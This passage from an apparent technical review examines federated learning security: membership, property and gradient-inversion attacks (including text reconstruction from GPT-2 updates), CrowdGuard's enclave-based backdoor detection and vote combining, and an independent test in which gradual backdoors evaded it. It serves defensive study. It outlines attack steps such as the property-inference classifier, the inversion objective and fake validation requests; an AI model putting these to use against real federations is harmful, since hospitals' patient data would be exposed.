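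In ordinary federated learning, only the server has the individual models that this comparison requires. If the server sent them out unprotected for testing, every validating client would have them too. More local training would not protect the hospitals, since it tends to lower the loss on training records further. Non-IID data could mislead the attacker, though. If hospital 7 is the only one that treats a rare disease, its model will probably do better on any patient with that disease, including patients whose records were not in its training data.

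*Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a membership inference attack on federated genomics models. The attack ranked first in two tiers of a red-team challenge run by NIST, the US standards institute. The models had no added noise in one tier and very little in the other. The ranking doesn't show how many people's records the attack could identify.

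### Property inference

Property inference reveals something about a training set as a whole, such as the proportion of patients with a sensitive attribute. The property can be unrelated to the model's task. Kuehne-Schlinkert (2026), in *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning*, credits Melis and colleagues with showing this in 2019.

The version that Ait Messaoud and colleagues tested works as follows:

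1. The attacker collects examples of its own, some with the property and some without.
2. It computes the gradients that both kinds produce on the global models from several rounds.
3. It trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of gradient apart.
4. It subtracts one round's global model from the next and gives the difference to the classifier, which estimates how likely it is that the training data had the property.

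This attack reached an AUC of 0.99 on LeNet-5. It used only global models, which every client receives, so it could show that some client had data with the property but not which one. The same method applied to a single update would point to a particular client.

According to Du and colleagues, published attacks can also infer which classes a client trained on and how many examples it had of each, in some cases from an update that covers several batches. They note that labels can be sensitive, for example when they record what a person has bought.

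### Reconstruction

Reconstruction attacks try to recover the training examples themselves. The usual method is gradient inversion, in which the attacker starts with a random image and computes the update it would produce on the global model. The attacker then changes the pixels step by step until that update resembles the real one. In the form that Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2020, the attacker searches for the image x that minimises:

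1 − cos(g(x), g*) + λ × TV(x)

Here g(x) is the gradient the guessed image x produces, g* is the gradient the attacker observed, and cos is their cosine similarity. TV(x) measures how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ, so this term favours smooth, natural-looking images. λ sets the term's weight.

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) cites early attacks that reconstructed high-resolution images and images from large batches. Many of these results depended on simplified models or unusual training conditions. The Geiping attack's reconstructions become visibly worse when the batch grows from 8 to 16 small photographs. Geiping and colleagues also attacked updates from several local training steps, but only with up to eight images in the client's dataset. In their own test, Ait Messaoud and colleagues report a reconstruction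 with an image loss below 1, but it is hard to tell from this figure how recognisable the picture was.

CrowdGuard's experiments are a very different setting. Each client has 2,560 images and trains in batches of 64 for ten epochs, or passes through the data. Rieger and colleagues don't say whether all ten passes take place within one round. If they do, the number of training steps is:

U = E × N / B = 10 × 2,560 / 64 = 400

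where E is the number of passes, N the number of examples and B the batch size. As *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) sets out, the client shuffles its data into new batches on every pass. The recipient sees only the total change after the last step. In the linear-layer example, the ratio would now blend all 2,560 images, each counted ten times with a different g. An attack designed to match a single gradient doesn't apply directly.

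Du and colleagues prove that reconstruction becomes much harder as the number of local steps grows. In their experiments, gradient inversion worked only in the early stages of training, and the reconstructed images lacked the fine details that would have made them sensitive. CrowdGuard's default experiment starts at round 1,000, when the global model is already well trained, so both findings suggest that the attack would be less effective there.

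Valadi and colleagues go further, concluding that for image classification and object detection, reconstruction is improbable in modern systems even when the batch contains a single image. They tested a strong attacker that knows the labels and can use the running averages that many image models keep of their internal activations. After each batch, such a model typically sets the new average to 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's own value. If the global model has an average of 0.50 and a client returns 0.53 after one step, the batch's value must have been (0.53 − 0.45) / 0.1 = 0.8. The attacker can then look for images whose activations also match this value. All three object detectors they tested still resisted the attack when clients trained normally, but one became vulnerable when clients trained with the averages frozen.

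This is good evidence that a curious client could not simply open an image model's update and view the scans behind it. However, Valadi and colleagues exclude attackers who have a generative model trained on similar data, and they acknowledge that such attacks can be considerably stronger. A rival hospital has the data to train such a model. The study also assumes an honest server and covers only images. Five of its seven authors work for Scaleout Systems, which sells federated-learning software, although their conclusion agrees with that of Du and colleagues.

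For text, the evidence has changed since 2024, when Du and colleagues considered gradient inversion a limited threat to language models. *SOMP* (2026) reconstructed film reviews from updates to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each update came from several passes of local training in batches of four. The ROUGE-1 score below measures how many words the reconstruction shares with the original, with 100 as a perfect match.

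| Local passes | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 97.5 |
| 10 | 95.3 |
| 20 | 95.7 |

Ten times as many training passes lowered the attack's score by less than four points. This contradicts the idea that local training protects data in general, though the batches of four were much smaller than CrowdGuard's 64. Text is probably easier to recover than images partly because its words come from a fixed list, so an attacker can test candidate words instead of adjusting thousands of pixels. Hospitals that jointly train a model on doctors' notes should therefore not rely on the reassuring results for scans.

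### More parties see each update

Federated learning already exposes clients to one another to some extent. Every client receives the global model each round and can run membership and property attacks on it. In a 2017 attack by Hitaj and colleagues, a malicious client used the shared model to train an image generator that learned to produce typical examples of a class the client had no images of. These attacks must work from an average of everyone's updates, and the results don't identify whose data they concern.

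Client-side testing of single updates would remove both limits. In CrowdGuard's default federation of 20 clients, each client checks all the others' models. Without an enclave, the server and 19 other clients would see each update, instead of the server alone. The experiments assume that nine of the 20 clients are malicious, so each honest client would hand its update to nine potential attackers in every round, and they could pool what they learned.

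Sending each update to fewer testers only delays a client's exposure to malicious testers. In a large federation where 10% of clients are malicious, an update sent to three random testers has a 27% chance of reaching at least one malicious client. After ten rounds, the chance that any of a given client's updates has reached one is 96%.

Removing the senders' names would help little in a small federation, because a model that is unusually good at reading children's scans probably comes from the children's hospital. It is also difficult to catch a client that only analyses the models it receives. Kuehne-Schlinkert proposes that the server give each client a secret test calculation every round and check the answer. This caught both of the active attacks he tried without false alarms, because those attackers had altered the shared model. But a client that only analyses the models returns correct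 answers. The only sign is a slight delay, and no version of the test for this delay was both sensitive and reliable under realistic network conditions.

Regulators have taken the risk from other participants seriously. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the model weights might contain sensitive information that one participant could extract from the other's update, though not easily. With only two clients, averaging offers no protection, since each can recover the other's update by subtracting its own from the average. The providers did not extend the project, but the Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that participants assess the specific risks.

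### What the votes reveal

A validating client's votes depend on its private data, so whoever chooses the models it tests can also learn about that data from the votes. Rieger and colleagues mention that a dishonest server could send fake validation requests for this purpose, but they don't measure how much it could learn.

A server could use clients' votes on updates to find out which hospitals treat a certain disease. It would train the global model to fail on scans of that disease, then send it out as if it were a client's update. Hospitals with such scans would see the failure and vote against the model, while the others would notice nothing unusual. Each vote therefore answers one yes-or-no question about a hospital's data. With five fake models per round, the server could ask each hospital 500 questions in 100 rounds. Schemes that collect more detailed reports, such as FLShield, which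 collects loss changes for each class, would reveal more per question.

Under CrowdGuard's test, a server might even be able to find out whether a client has a particular patient's scan. For each of the client's images, the test calculates the ratio of how strongly a model's layers react to how strongly the layers of the client's own model do. It subtracts 1 from this ratio, squares the result and averages it over all the images of a class. An ordinary model has ratios near 1 and so scores near 0. Suppose a fake model behaves normally except that one particular scan produces a ratio of 1,000. With 256 images in the class, the average is still (1,000 − 1)² / 256, or about 3,900. The client would very probably reject the model, and the server would learn that the client has the scan. This calculation shows only that averaging would not hide the reaction, and building a model that reacts to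 one scan alone would take skill.

CrowdGuard has clients verify the server's code through attestation before they take part, so that the server cannot invent models or read individual votes. But a malicious client can submit a specially made model as its own update and try to work out from the next global model whether the server accepted it. This probe would be much weaker than reading individual votes, because it reveals only the group's combined verdict, which a record held by just one client would rarely change.

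## How does a TEE hide the updates from the client that checks them?

CrowdGuard sends each client's update to the other clients in encrypted form. An enclave on the receiving client's machine decrypts the update, tests it on that client's data and sends back a vote, without revealing the update to the client.

### The two attackers

Rieger and colleagues designed the system to withstand two attackers. The first is a poisoner who wants to secretly plant a backdoor in the global model. The poisoner fully controls some clients, can use both data poisoning and model poisoning, and knows every algorithm that the server and the honest clients run. But Rieger and colleagues assume that the poisoner controls fewer than half of all clients, and fewer than half of those in any one round.

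If the server picks clients at random, the limit for each round is a stronger assumption than the overall limit. If 45 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 20, at least 10 of the 20 will be malicious in about 40% of rounds. If the same 20 hospitals take part in every round, the two limits are the same.

The second is a privacy attacker who wants to learn about clients' data from their individual updates. This attacker controls the server, including its operating system, and may also control some clients. For example, the company that runs the server might collude with one of the hospitals.

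### What happens in a round

Setting up the federation takes two steps:

1. Each client starts an enclave on its own machine and loads its private data into it.
2. The server uses remote attestation to check that each client's enclave is genuine and runs the agreed test program. Clients check the server's enclave in the same way.

Each training round then goes as follows:

3. The clients receive the global model and train it on their own data. They can do this inside or outside an enclave.
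4. Each client encrypts its trained model and sends it to the server's enclave.
5. The server's enclave sends the models, again encrypted, to the clients' enclaves.
6. Each client's enclave runs the models on the client's data, compares how their internal layers react and labels each model benign or suspicious. It doesn't test the client's own model, which counts as benign by default.
7. The clients' enclaves send these votes to the server's enclave.
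8. The server's enclave combines the votes, removes the rejected models, averages the rest and sends the new global model to the clients.

With 20 clients, each client's enclave tests the other 19 clients' models, so the server's enclave receives 380 votes. The table shows who could read the data at each stage if the hardware works as intended.

| Steps | Data | Who can read it without enclaves | Who can read it with enclaves |
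|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A client's private data | That client | That client |
| 4–5 | A client's update | That client, the server's operator and the 19 other clients | That client |
| 6 | The update's layer outputs on a validating client's data | The validating client | Nobody |
| 7 | A client's votes | That client and the server's operator | Nobody |
| 8 | The new global model | Every client and the server's operator | Every client, and the operator if it controls one |

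The layer outputs in step 6 need as much protection as the update itself, because a client that could read a model's outputs on records of its choice could run a membership inference attack without seeing the weights. The enclave therefore releases only one yes-or-no vote for each model. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the test holds about 94,000 numbers in memory for each image. If the enclave lacks the memory to hold all the models at once, it can store some of them encrypted on the client's disk, or the server can send them one at a time.

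The enclave also tests the exact model the other client trained. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, protect privacy by adding noise to the models they send out. Rieger and colleagues object that too little noise fails to protect the data, while too much distorts the test results.

### Why both sides need enclaves

The server and the clients both need enclaves: the server's enclave stops its operator from reading the updates and votes, and the clients' enclaves stop them from reading the updates they are sent to check. Earlier systems also moved the server's work into an enclave. Rieger and colleagues cite PPFL, which runs both training and averaging in TEEs, and a version of Krum that runs on Intel SGX, but neither uses clients' data to test other clients' updates.

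The clients could instead send their data to the server's enclave, which would do all the testing. Rieger and colleagues reject this because clients are reluctant to share their data and large datasets take a lot of network traffic. Traffic would not have been a problem in their own experiments. A client's 2,560 CIFAR-10 images take up about 8 MB uncompressed, and the client would have to send them only once. With client-side testing, each client would receive about 70 MB every round, assuming nineteen models of 3.67 MB, the size that Zhao and colleagues used to estimate traffic. Medical scans are far larger than CIFAR-10 images, however, so the comparison could differ for hospitals. The clients' reluctance is the better reason, since anyone who broke into the server's enclave would get every hospital's patient records.

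The server must attest the clients' enclaves before sending any models, because a malicious client could otherwise run a program that returned plausible votes while saving a copy of every model.

The clients have to attest the server's enclave to prevent fake validation requests, which could reveal information about their data. To exploit such requests, a dishonest operator would need to insert its own models and read an individual client's votes, so the agreed server program must allow neither. If the operator modified the program to allow them, the program's hash would change and the clients would refuse to take part. If the operator ran the agreed program outside an enclave, it could not produce a valid attestation report.

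A client should also check the program in its own enclave, because it will give that program its patients' records and won't be able to read the encrypted messages the program sends out. CrowdGuard's code is public, so a client can at least inspect it before loading any data.

### Secret updates and honest votes

A malicious client can still load false test data, such as mislabelled photographs or random noise, into a genuine enclave, which would then return misleading votes. Rieger and colleagues therefore say that the client-side enclaves guarantee the secrecy of the models but not the integrity of the votes.

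They assume that a malicious client can produce any votes it likes in this way. This is the safer assumption, because the client knows both the program and its own poisoned model. It may be too pessimistic, though, because the client would have to find data that makes a fixed program accept the poisoned models and reject the honest ones, which the client cannot read.

CrowdGuard relies on an honest majority of clients, and on how the server's enclave combines their votes, to counter false votes. Secrecy and detection can therefore fail independently. If most clients were malicious, they could vote a backdoor into the global model even though the enclaves would still hide every update. If a malicious client broke into its own enclave, it could read the other clients' updates, but it would gain no extra influence over the vote, because the design already assumes that it can vote however it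 likes.

Running the training in the same enclave as the test could make it harder for a client to lie, because the enclave could require the client to use the same data for both. But a client could still load poisoned data and use it for both. Checking that the data files haven't changed would not solve this, because an unchanged file can still contain false labels.

*PoCQ* deals with dishonest validators by having them publish evidence for every decision, which other clients can recompute or challenge. This would be difficult in CrowdGuard, where each vote depends on one client's private data and on models that other clients may not see. Another client could check a vote only if it had access to both, or if another enclave repeated the test on the same data.

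The client must not be able to read its own enclave's votes either. Suppose a hospital loads many copies of one patient's record as its test data. If another hospital's model reacts unusually to that record, the vote might reveal that the other hospital had trained on it. Rieger and colleagues discuss false test data only as a way to manipulate votes, but encrypting the votes before they leave the enclave also prevents this privacy attack. The enclave would also have to prevent other leaks of the result to the client, such as through error messages or log files.

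### What still leaves the enclave

Every client receives the new global model, and the enclaves don't stop clients from analysing it. Rieger and colleagues exclude attacks on the global model from their work. They argue that averaging prevents an attacker from linking what it learns to a particular client and smooths the weights. This protection depends on how many honest updates are in the average. If nine of 20 clients are malicious, they can pool their updates, subtract them from the total and work out the average of the 11 honest ones. If one of three hospitals is malicious, it can work out the average of the other two hospitals' updates.

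Detection also reduces the number of updates in the average. If CrowdGuard rejects all nine poisoned updates, the global model is the average of the 11 honest ones. Wrongly rejecting honest updates would reduce that number further.

The server's operator can't read the messages, but it still controls the network connection. It could block every honest client except one, so that the average contained one unknown update and several from clients under its control. Subtracting the known updates would reveal the remaining one. The server's program could require a minimum number of updates before averaging, and clients could confirm this rule through attestation, but the operator could reach the minimum by adding clients of its own. Attestation doesn't show that a machine running the right program belongs to a real hospital, so the federation also needs a reliable way to decide who may join.

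Restarting the server's enclave could create a similar problem. As Takagi and Hasegawa explain, enclaves are volatile, which means that they lose their contents when they stop, although they can save data by sealing it. Sealing encrypts the data so that only the enclave can read it again. Suppose the server's enclave seals the clients' updates before averaging them, and the operator then restarts it and withholds the update from client 7. For one weight, the average difference is 0.100 with all 20 updates and 0.0895 with the other 19. The operator can then calculate:

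20 × 0.100 − 19 × 0.0895 ≈ 0.3

This is client 7's difference for that weight, and repeating the calculation for every weight would reveal the whole update. The enclave could prevent this by using new keys in each round and never averaging the same updates twice, but it would need a reliable record of what it had already done. Rieger and colleagues don't describe how CrowdGuard would handle a restart.

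It is also unclear who should learn which updates the server rejected. Rieger and colleagues see an advantage in filtering because it lets a federation identify malicious clients and exclude them permanently. But if the enclave gave the operator a list of rejected clients, the operator would learn whether the group accepted each update. An operator that also controlled a client could then submit a specially made model and see the group's decision directly. The enclave could avoid this by keeping the list secret and excluding clients itself after repeated rejections, although an excluded client would probably notice.

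### From the paper to working software

Rieger and colleagues wrote that they were integrating CrowdGuard into OpenFL, an open-source federated learning framework hosted by the Linux Foundation, to make it usable in real applications. Intel helped fund the research, promotes OpenFL, and provides the enclave technology that OpenFL supports.

CrowdGuard became an example in OpenFL rather than a standard feature. OpenFL's *Releases* lists it in version 1.6 under community research, and Intel describes it the same way in its announcement. The example uses OpenFL's Workflow API, which at the time could run only local simulations, although an experimental tool could convert a workflow to run on several machines. A local simulation can test how well the detection works, but not whether separate organisations can read one another's updates.

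In May 2025, a developer adapted the example to run on several machines, according to an Exceeds profile page that appears to be automatically generated. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of openfederatedlearning* offers some support by listing a contributor with the same name in version 1.9. The software for running workflows on several machines was experimental. When the OpenFL team introduced it in version 1.7, they advised people to use it only in internal environments and with artificial or public data. In version 1.9 they were still working to make it ready for production. OpenFL's *Experimental Features* lists the Workflow interface as not ready for production.

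OpenFL supports enclaves, but Intel describes this support for a different interface, the Task Runner API. That interface can package a program to run in Intel SGX using Gramine, the library Rieger and colleagues used in their experiments. Intel's *Deploy Federated Learning More Securely with OpenFL* also describes a central service that attests the server and the clients. Most of the necessary parts therefore exist, but OpenFL's release notes up to version 1.9 don't mention anyone running the CrowdGuard example in enclaves.

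No scheme from 2025 or 2026 appears to test other clients' updates inside client enclaves. In *PoCQ* and the system by Carney and colleagues, clients check updates without enclaves. Other recent work uses TEEs for different tasks. For example, Takagi and Hasegawa combine the updates in an enclave, which requires less work from clients than combining them with cryptography.

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) uses each client's TEE to check that client's training. The TEE records which steps the training program ran and how values such as weights and gradients changed. It then signs a hash of these records, the update and a fresh challenge from the server. The challenge prevents the client from resubmitting an old update. If the records show that something interfered with the training, the server excludes the update. This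 could catch a client that multiplies its update by 20 after training. But if a client mislabels its data and runs the training program correctly, the records alone would not reveal the poisoning.

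## How well does detection inside the enclave work?

In the tests reported in its own paper, CrowdGuard caught every poisoned update and accepted every honest one in nearly every setting. In an independent test in 2025, however, three kinds of backdoor each reached an accuracy of at least 96% despite CrowdGuard.

The method looks for a backdoor's side effects inside the model. A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. An attacker can train the final layer to give normal answers on ordinary images. Rieger and colleagues argue that the attacker can't also keep all the hidden layers before it normal, because the backdoor has to change some of them to work.

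### Scoring each model

The client's enclave scores the models as follows:

1. It runs each of the client's images through the global model and through every client's model, and records the output of every layer.
2. For each image and layer, it measures how far each model's output is from the global model's output. It does this with both Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, and cosine distance, which measures only a difference in direction.
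3. It divides each distance by the distance for the validating client's own model, which the client assumes to be honest.
4. It subtracts 1 from this ratio and squares the result, but keeps the sign.
5. It averages the results over all images of the same class.

Rieger and colleagues call the result the Hidden Layer Backdoor Inspection Metric. With d for a model's distance from the global model, the score in step 4 is:

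r = d(tested model) / d(own model)

score = sign(r − 1) × (r − 1)²

Suppose the client's own model moves one layer's output on a car image by a Euclidean distance of 0.20:

| Model | Distance from the global model | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's own | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Honest client A | 0.22 | 1.1 | +0.01 |
| Honest client B | 0.18 | 0.9 | −0.01 |
| Poisoned | 0.40 | 2.0 | +1.00 |

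The poisoned model's distance is less than twice that of client A's model, but its score is 100 times as large. When Rieger and colleagues plotted the cosine distances for one class without this step, they couldn't clearly identify the poisoned models.

The two distances measure different kinds of change. If the global model outputs (3, 4) and a client's model outputs (6, 8), the direction is the same, so the cosine distance is 0, but the Euclidean distance is 5. If the client's model outputs (4, 3) instead, the length is the same but the direction differs, and the cosine distance is 0.04.

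Averaging by class keeps a change in one class from being hidden by the others. The test measures six layers of the CIFAR-10 network, five hidden layers and the final one. For each distance, a client with images of all ten classes therefore gets 60 scores per model, while a client with only one class gets six.

### Pruning the suspicious models

The enclave then decides which scores are abnormal, separately for each distance. It first uses principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores to a single number, the weighted combination on which the models differ most. In the experiments, this number captured more than 65% of the variation between models, and usually more than 80%.

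Next, the enclave splits the models at the median and compares the two halves. The method assumes that most clients are honest, so the median should come from an honest client. If all the clients are honest, the models above the median should be about as far from it as those below.

Suppose 11 honest models have values between −0.3 and +0.3, and nine poisoned ones have values between 2 and 4. The median of the 20 values lies between the two highest honest values. The ten models below the median are all honest and close to it. Nine of the ten above it are poisoned and far away, so the two halves clearly differ.

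The enclave checks for such differences in five ways:

- Student's t-test compares the average distances from the median.
- The Levene test compares how widely the distances vary.
- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two distributions as a whole.
- A boxplot rule looks for single outliers.
- The three-sigma rule looks for values more than three standard deviations from the mean.

The three statistical tests use a significance level of 0.01, so each should raise a false alarm in about 1% of cases where the two halves follow the same distribution. If any of the five checks finds a difference, the enclave sorts the models into two clusters and discards the smaller one. In the example, this removes the nine poisoned models. The enclave repeats the process on the remaining models until none of the five checks finds a difference.

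Repeating the pruning helps when attackers plant different backdoors, because the poisoned models may not form a single cluster. In the default experiment, the enclave pruned twice and found nothing suspicious on the third pass. Rieger and colleagues made pruning stop once about half the models are gone, because without this limit the enclave rejected honest models in a few experiments.

Individual clients will still make mistakes. With three tests at the 1% level for each of two distances, a client would raise a false alarm in about 6% of rounds without an attack if the tests were independent. In a federation of 20 clients, that is about one client per round, before counting the two outlier rules. A stricter significance level would reduce false alarms but miss more backdoors. (Rieger and colleagues describe this trade-off the other way round in one passage.)

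### Why the test needs whole models

The enclave needs the complete model to record its layer outputs. Running a masked update from secure aggregation would produce meaningless outputs. An average of several updates would run, but the honest updates would dilute the poisoned model's unusual outputs, and the test couldn't identify which client had caused them.

The test also needs to examine every layer. Rieger and colleagues point out that an attacker could hide the backdoor in any layers it skipped. They make this criticism of FLARE, an earlier defence that examines only one layer and uses data held by the server.

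The enclave's secrecy may also help detection. In their conference slides, Rieger and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot access honest models. An attacker who could read those models would have better examples to imitate than a model trained on the attacker's own data.

### Combining the votes

Each client sends the server a ballot with one vote per model. Under plain majority voting, the server would reject a model if more than half the clients voted against it. When many clients are malicious, even a few wrong votes from honest clients could change the result.

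Suppose 11 clients are honest and 9 are malicious, and the malicious ones vote to accept everything. If every honest client detects a poisoned update, the server rejects it by 11 votes to 9. If one honest client misses the backdoor, the vote is tied at 10 to 10, so there is no majority for rejection and the update enters the global model.

CrowdGuard's server instead compares whole ballots, in two stages:

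1. It sorts the ballots into two groups by similarity and discards the smaller group.
2. It finds the most common ballot in the larger group and applies its verdicts to all the models.

In the example, ten honest clients vote to reject all nine poisoned updates, and one votes to reject only eight. The mistaken ballot differs from the other honest ballots in one vote and from the malicious ballots in eight, so it is grouped with the honest ones. The server discards the nine malicious ballots and follows the ten identical ballots among the remaining 11, so the honest client's mistake has no effect.

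Rieger and colleagues tested each stage alone and both together. The table shows the share of poisoned updates that the server caught. The server rejected no honest updates in any of these cases.

| Votes | Plain majority | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients accept everything, and one honest client misses one poisoned update | 88.9% | 88.9% | 100% | 100% |
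| The same, but two honest clients each miss one | 77.8% | 77.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Default votes, but two clients wrongly reject the same honest update | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Half the malicious clients accept everything and half reject everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The figures of 88.9% and 77.8% are eight and seven out of nine. The second stage alone can fail completely because it counts only identical ballots. With two honest mistakes, there were nine correct ballots and nine malicious ones, and the server in this test accepted every poisoned update.

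The table leaves out a harder case, in which the malicious clients vote correctly on everything except one poisoned update, giving up eight of their nine updates to get the last one accepted. Their ballots then differ from the honest ones in a single vote. If one honest client also misses that update, its ballot matches the malicious ones, and the server has ten ballots of each kind. If two honest clients miss it, the malicious version wins 11 to 9. Rieger and colleagues expect the second stage to handle ballots like these, but that works only if the honest clients hardly ever miss the chosen update. But the attacker would gain less, since its one update would be averaged with 11 honest ones.

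### The authors' own results

By default, the experiments used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, nine of them malicious. The attackers used constrain-and-scale to disguise a semantic backdoor, which responds to a natural feature such as a striped background behind a car. Each client had images of essentially one class, so most clients' data had nothing in common. Rieger and colleagues then changed one setting at a time:

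| Setting | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Share of malicious clients | 10–40% of 10 clients, 5–45% of 20, 1–49% of 100 |
| Poisoned share of a malicious client's data | 10–90% |
| Weight on attacking rather than hiding (α) | 0.1–0.9 |
| Backdoor trigger | Pixel pattern, semantic feature, or every image of one class |
| Number of backdoors | One, or two at the same time |
| Spread of the data | From IID to completely separate classes |
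| Dataset | CIFAR-10 and MNIST |

The true-positive and true-negative rates were 100% in all these settings. CrowdGuard also caught two untargeted attacks, one that trained on random labels and one that trained the model to be as wrong as possible. In another test, all 20 clients were honest but 40% had the same main class, which might have made the others look like outliers. CrowdGuard rejected none of the 20.

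In one attempt to defeat the test, the attacker first trained an honest model, recorded its layer outputs and then trained the poisoned model to imitate them. This worked less well than keeping the poisoned model's weights close to the global model's, which was already part of the default attack. Rieger and colleagues explain that the attacker can't adapt to data it has never seen. Splitting the attackers into two groups, one with 10% of its data poisoned and the other with 30%, didn't help them either.

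The one exception was the first round of training, when the global model still had random weights. In the text, Rieger and colleagues write that CrowdGuard accepted every update, including the poisoned ones. Their results table instead lists a true-positive rate of 100% and a true-negative rate of 0%, which would mean that it rejected every update. The text is almost certainly right, because every client accepts its own model by default, so no client's ballot can reject every model. The failure did little harm. Backdoor accuracy stayed at 0%, and CrowdGuard caught every poisoned update from the next round on.

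These results cover more than 50 variations on one experiment. Both datasets contain small, simple images, and the CIFAR-10 model classified only 62% of its images correctly, while ordinary centrally trained networks exceed 90%. The results don't show how the layers of a large medical-imaging or language model would react.

In the 100-client experiment, giving each client 2,560 different images would take 256,000 images, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 for training. Unless the clients had smaller datasets in this run, many of them must have held some of the same images, which separate hospitals normally would not.

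Finally, the attackers' own models always had a backdoor accuracy of 100% before averaging, which makes the attack strong but also conspicuous. Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker who hides more carefully will produce a backdoor too weak to survive averaging. That may be true for a single round, but an attacker can repeat the attack over hundreds of rounds.

### Comparison with other defences

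In the same round of the default experiment in which Krum, Auror, FoolsGold and the median failed, Rieger and colleagues also tested CrowdGuard and two other defences:

| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy | Poisoned updates caught | Honest updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 62.0% | – | – |
| Attack, no defence | 80% | 61.5% | – | – |
| Added noise (differential privacy) | 80% | 50.6% | – | – |
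| Sub-models, by Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 61.2% | – | – |
| Median | 0% | 10.0% | – | – |
| FoolsGold | 0% | 10.0% | 100% | 9.0% |
| Krum | 100% | 63.8% | 88.9% | 0% |
| Auror | 80% | 68.4% | 0% | 100% |
| CrowdGuard | 0% | 62.0% | 100% | 100% |

CrowdGuard was the only defence that kept the backdoor out and left the model usable. Adding noise reduced accuracy by 11 percentage points and did not weaken the backdoor. Krum and the sub-model scheme did worse than no defence. Krum's detection rate of 88.9% is misleading. It rejected eight of the nine poisoned models because it rejects all but one of the 20 models, and the one it adopted was the ninth poisoned model.

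The test conditions favored CrowdGuard, because methods that compare updates with one another tend to fail on strongly non-IID data. The table therefore shows that CrowdGuard can work where the other methods fail, but not that it would outperform them by as much on data closer to IID.

BaFFLe needs a history of accepted models, so Rieger and colleagues tested it separately. They started from round 100, when the model was less well trained, and ran 30 rounds without attacks to build the history. The constrain-and-scale attack still reached a backdoor accuracy of 80% with BaFFLe, compared with 0% with CrowdGuard. This fits the argument for examining hidden layers, since BaFFLe uses only the model's final predictions. But tests in the BaFFLe paper showed that its results depend heavily on the length of the history, so a single run by Rieger and colleagues, who developed CrowdGuard, is weak evidence.

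### An independent test

Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, tested CrowdGuard and nine other defences against an attack that builds up a backdoor over many rounds. The simulated federation had 1,000 clients with CIFAR-10 images. Ten clients took part in each round, and for 300 rounds three of the ten were malicious, which is below the limit of half that CrowdGuard assumes.

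The attack planted one of three backdoors. The first made the model classify dogs as trucks, and the second made it classify Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. For the third, Neves removed all dogs from the honest clients' data, and the attackers trained the model to classify dogs as cats. The table shows the highest backdoor accuracy under five of the ten defences. DeepSight is a server-side filter that tries to infer which labels each client trained on, and norm clipping shrinks large updates without rejecting any.

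| Defence | Dogs as trucks | Southwest planes as trucks | Dogs as cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdGuard | 96.0% | 100% | 97.3% |
| FLShield | 81.8% | 98.5% | 93.2% |
| DeepSight | 71.6% | 98.5% | 90.8% |
| Krum | 94.2% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Norm clipping | 96.6% | 100% | 97.7% |

None of the ten defences prevented the backdoors, and CrowdGuard did about as badly as norm clipping. After Neves stopped the attack and let only honest clients train for another 600 rounds, backdoor accuracy under CrowdGuard was still 85% for the planes and 80% for dogs classified as cats, though it fell to 28% for dogs classified as trucks.

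This contradicts the claim by Rieger and colleagues that attackers who know the defence can't get around it. But it doesn't show how many poisoned updates CrowdGuard caught, because Neves reports only the highest backdoor accuracy reached at any point. Some of the accuracy in the last column can also be explained without an attack. A model that has never seen a dog may well call it a cat, and Neves notes that such backdoors sometimes started above 60% accuracy.

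The results most likely differ because the types of attack did. Rieger and colleagues tested models that already contained a complete backdoor, whereas Neves's attackers needed to make only a little progress in each round. Neves's triggers were also whole, natural images, and most of the attackers' training examples had correct labels, so the poisoned models were less likely to behave strangely on other clients' data.

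The small number of models per round may have contributed. With ten models, five lie on each side of the median. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can reach the 0.01 level only if every distance on one side is larger than every distance on the other, which happens by chance with probability 2/252, or 0.8%. Three poisoned models will rarely produce this pattern, because each side also has at least two honest models. But the other checks could still detect the poisoned models, and Rieger and colleagues got perfect results with ten clients against their own attack.

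Neves tested CrowdGuard only in this cross-device setting. In a cross-silo federation of 20 clients, four of them malicious, two of the three backdoors exceeded 90% accuracy when no defence was used. Nobody has therefore shown that the attack would succeed against CrowdGuard among a fixed group of hospitals, but it would be unwise to assume that it would fail.

Another of Neves's results shows that a filter can fail even if it blocks an attack in almost every round. FreqFed, a server-side filter that looks for unusual frequency patterns in the weights, rejected every update from a model replacement attack in 299 of 300 rounds. In the remaining round, it accepted all three malicious updates and rejected all the honest ones, which was enough to plant two of the three backdoors.

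### Newer detectors

The broader evidence on non-IID data is also discouraging. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) studied nine leading methods for rejecting poisoned updates before averaging, dividing the data among clients in six ways. Detection was significantly worse on non-IID data, even against a simple attack. They concluded that such methods can't resist backdoor attacks in realistic federations.

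Ye and colleagues note that an honest client with only one class of images behaves much like a backdoor attacker. CrowdGuard's default experiment is very close to this extreme case. Its perfect score there is its most impressive result and the one that most needs independent confirmation.

*Coward* (2025) reports that FLAME, an older filter that combines outlier detection with clipping and noise, caught between 5% and 97% of poisoned updates on CIFAR-100, depending on how the data were divided. Coward itself, a detector based on watermarks, caught 98–100% and wrongly rejected 3–9% of honest updates. The comparison doesn't include CrowdGuard.

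Several other recent detectors share CrowdGuard's idea of examining a model's behaviour or particular layers, but do so on the server:

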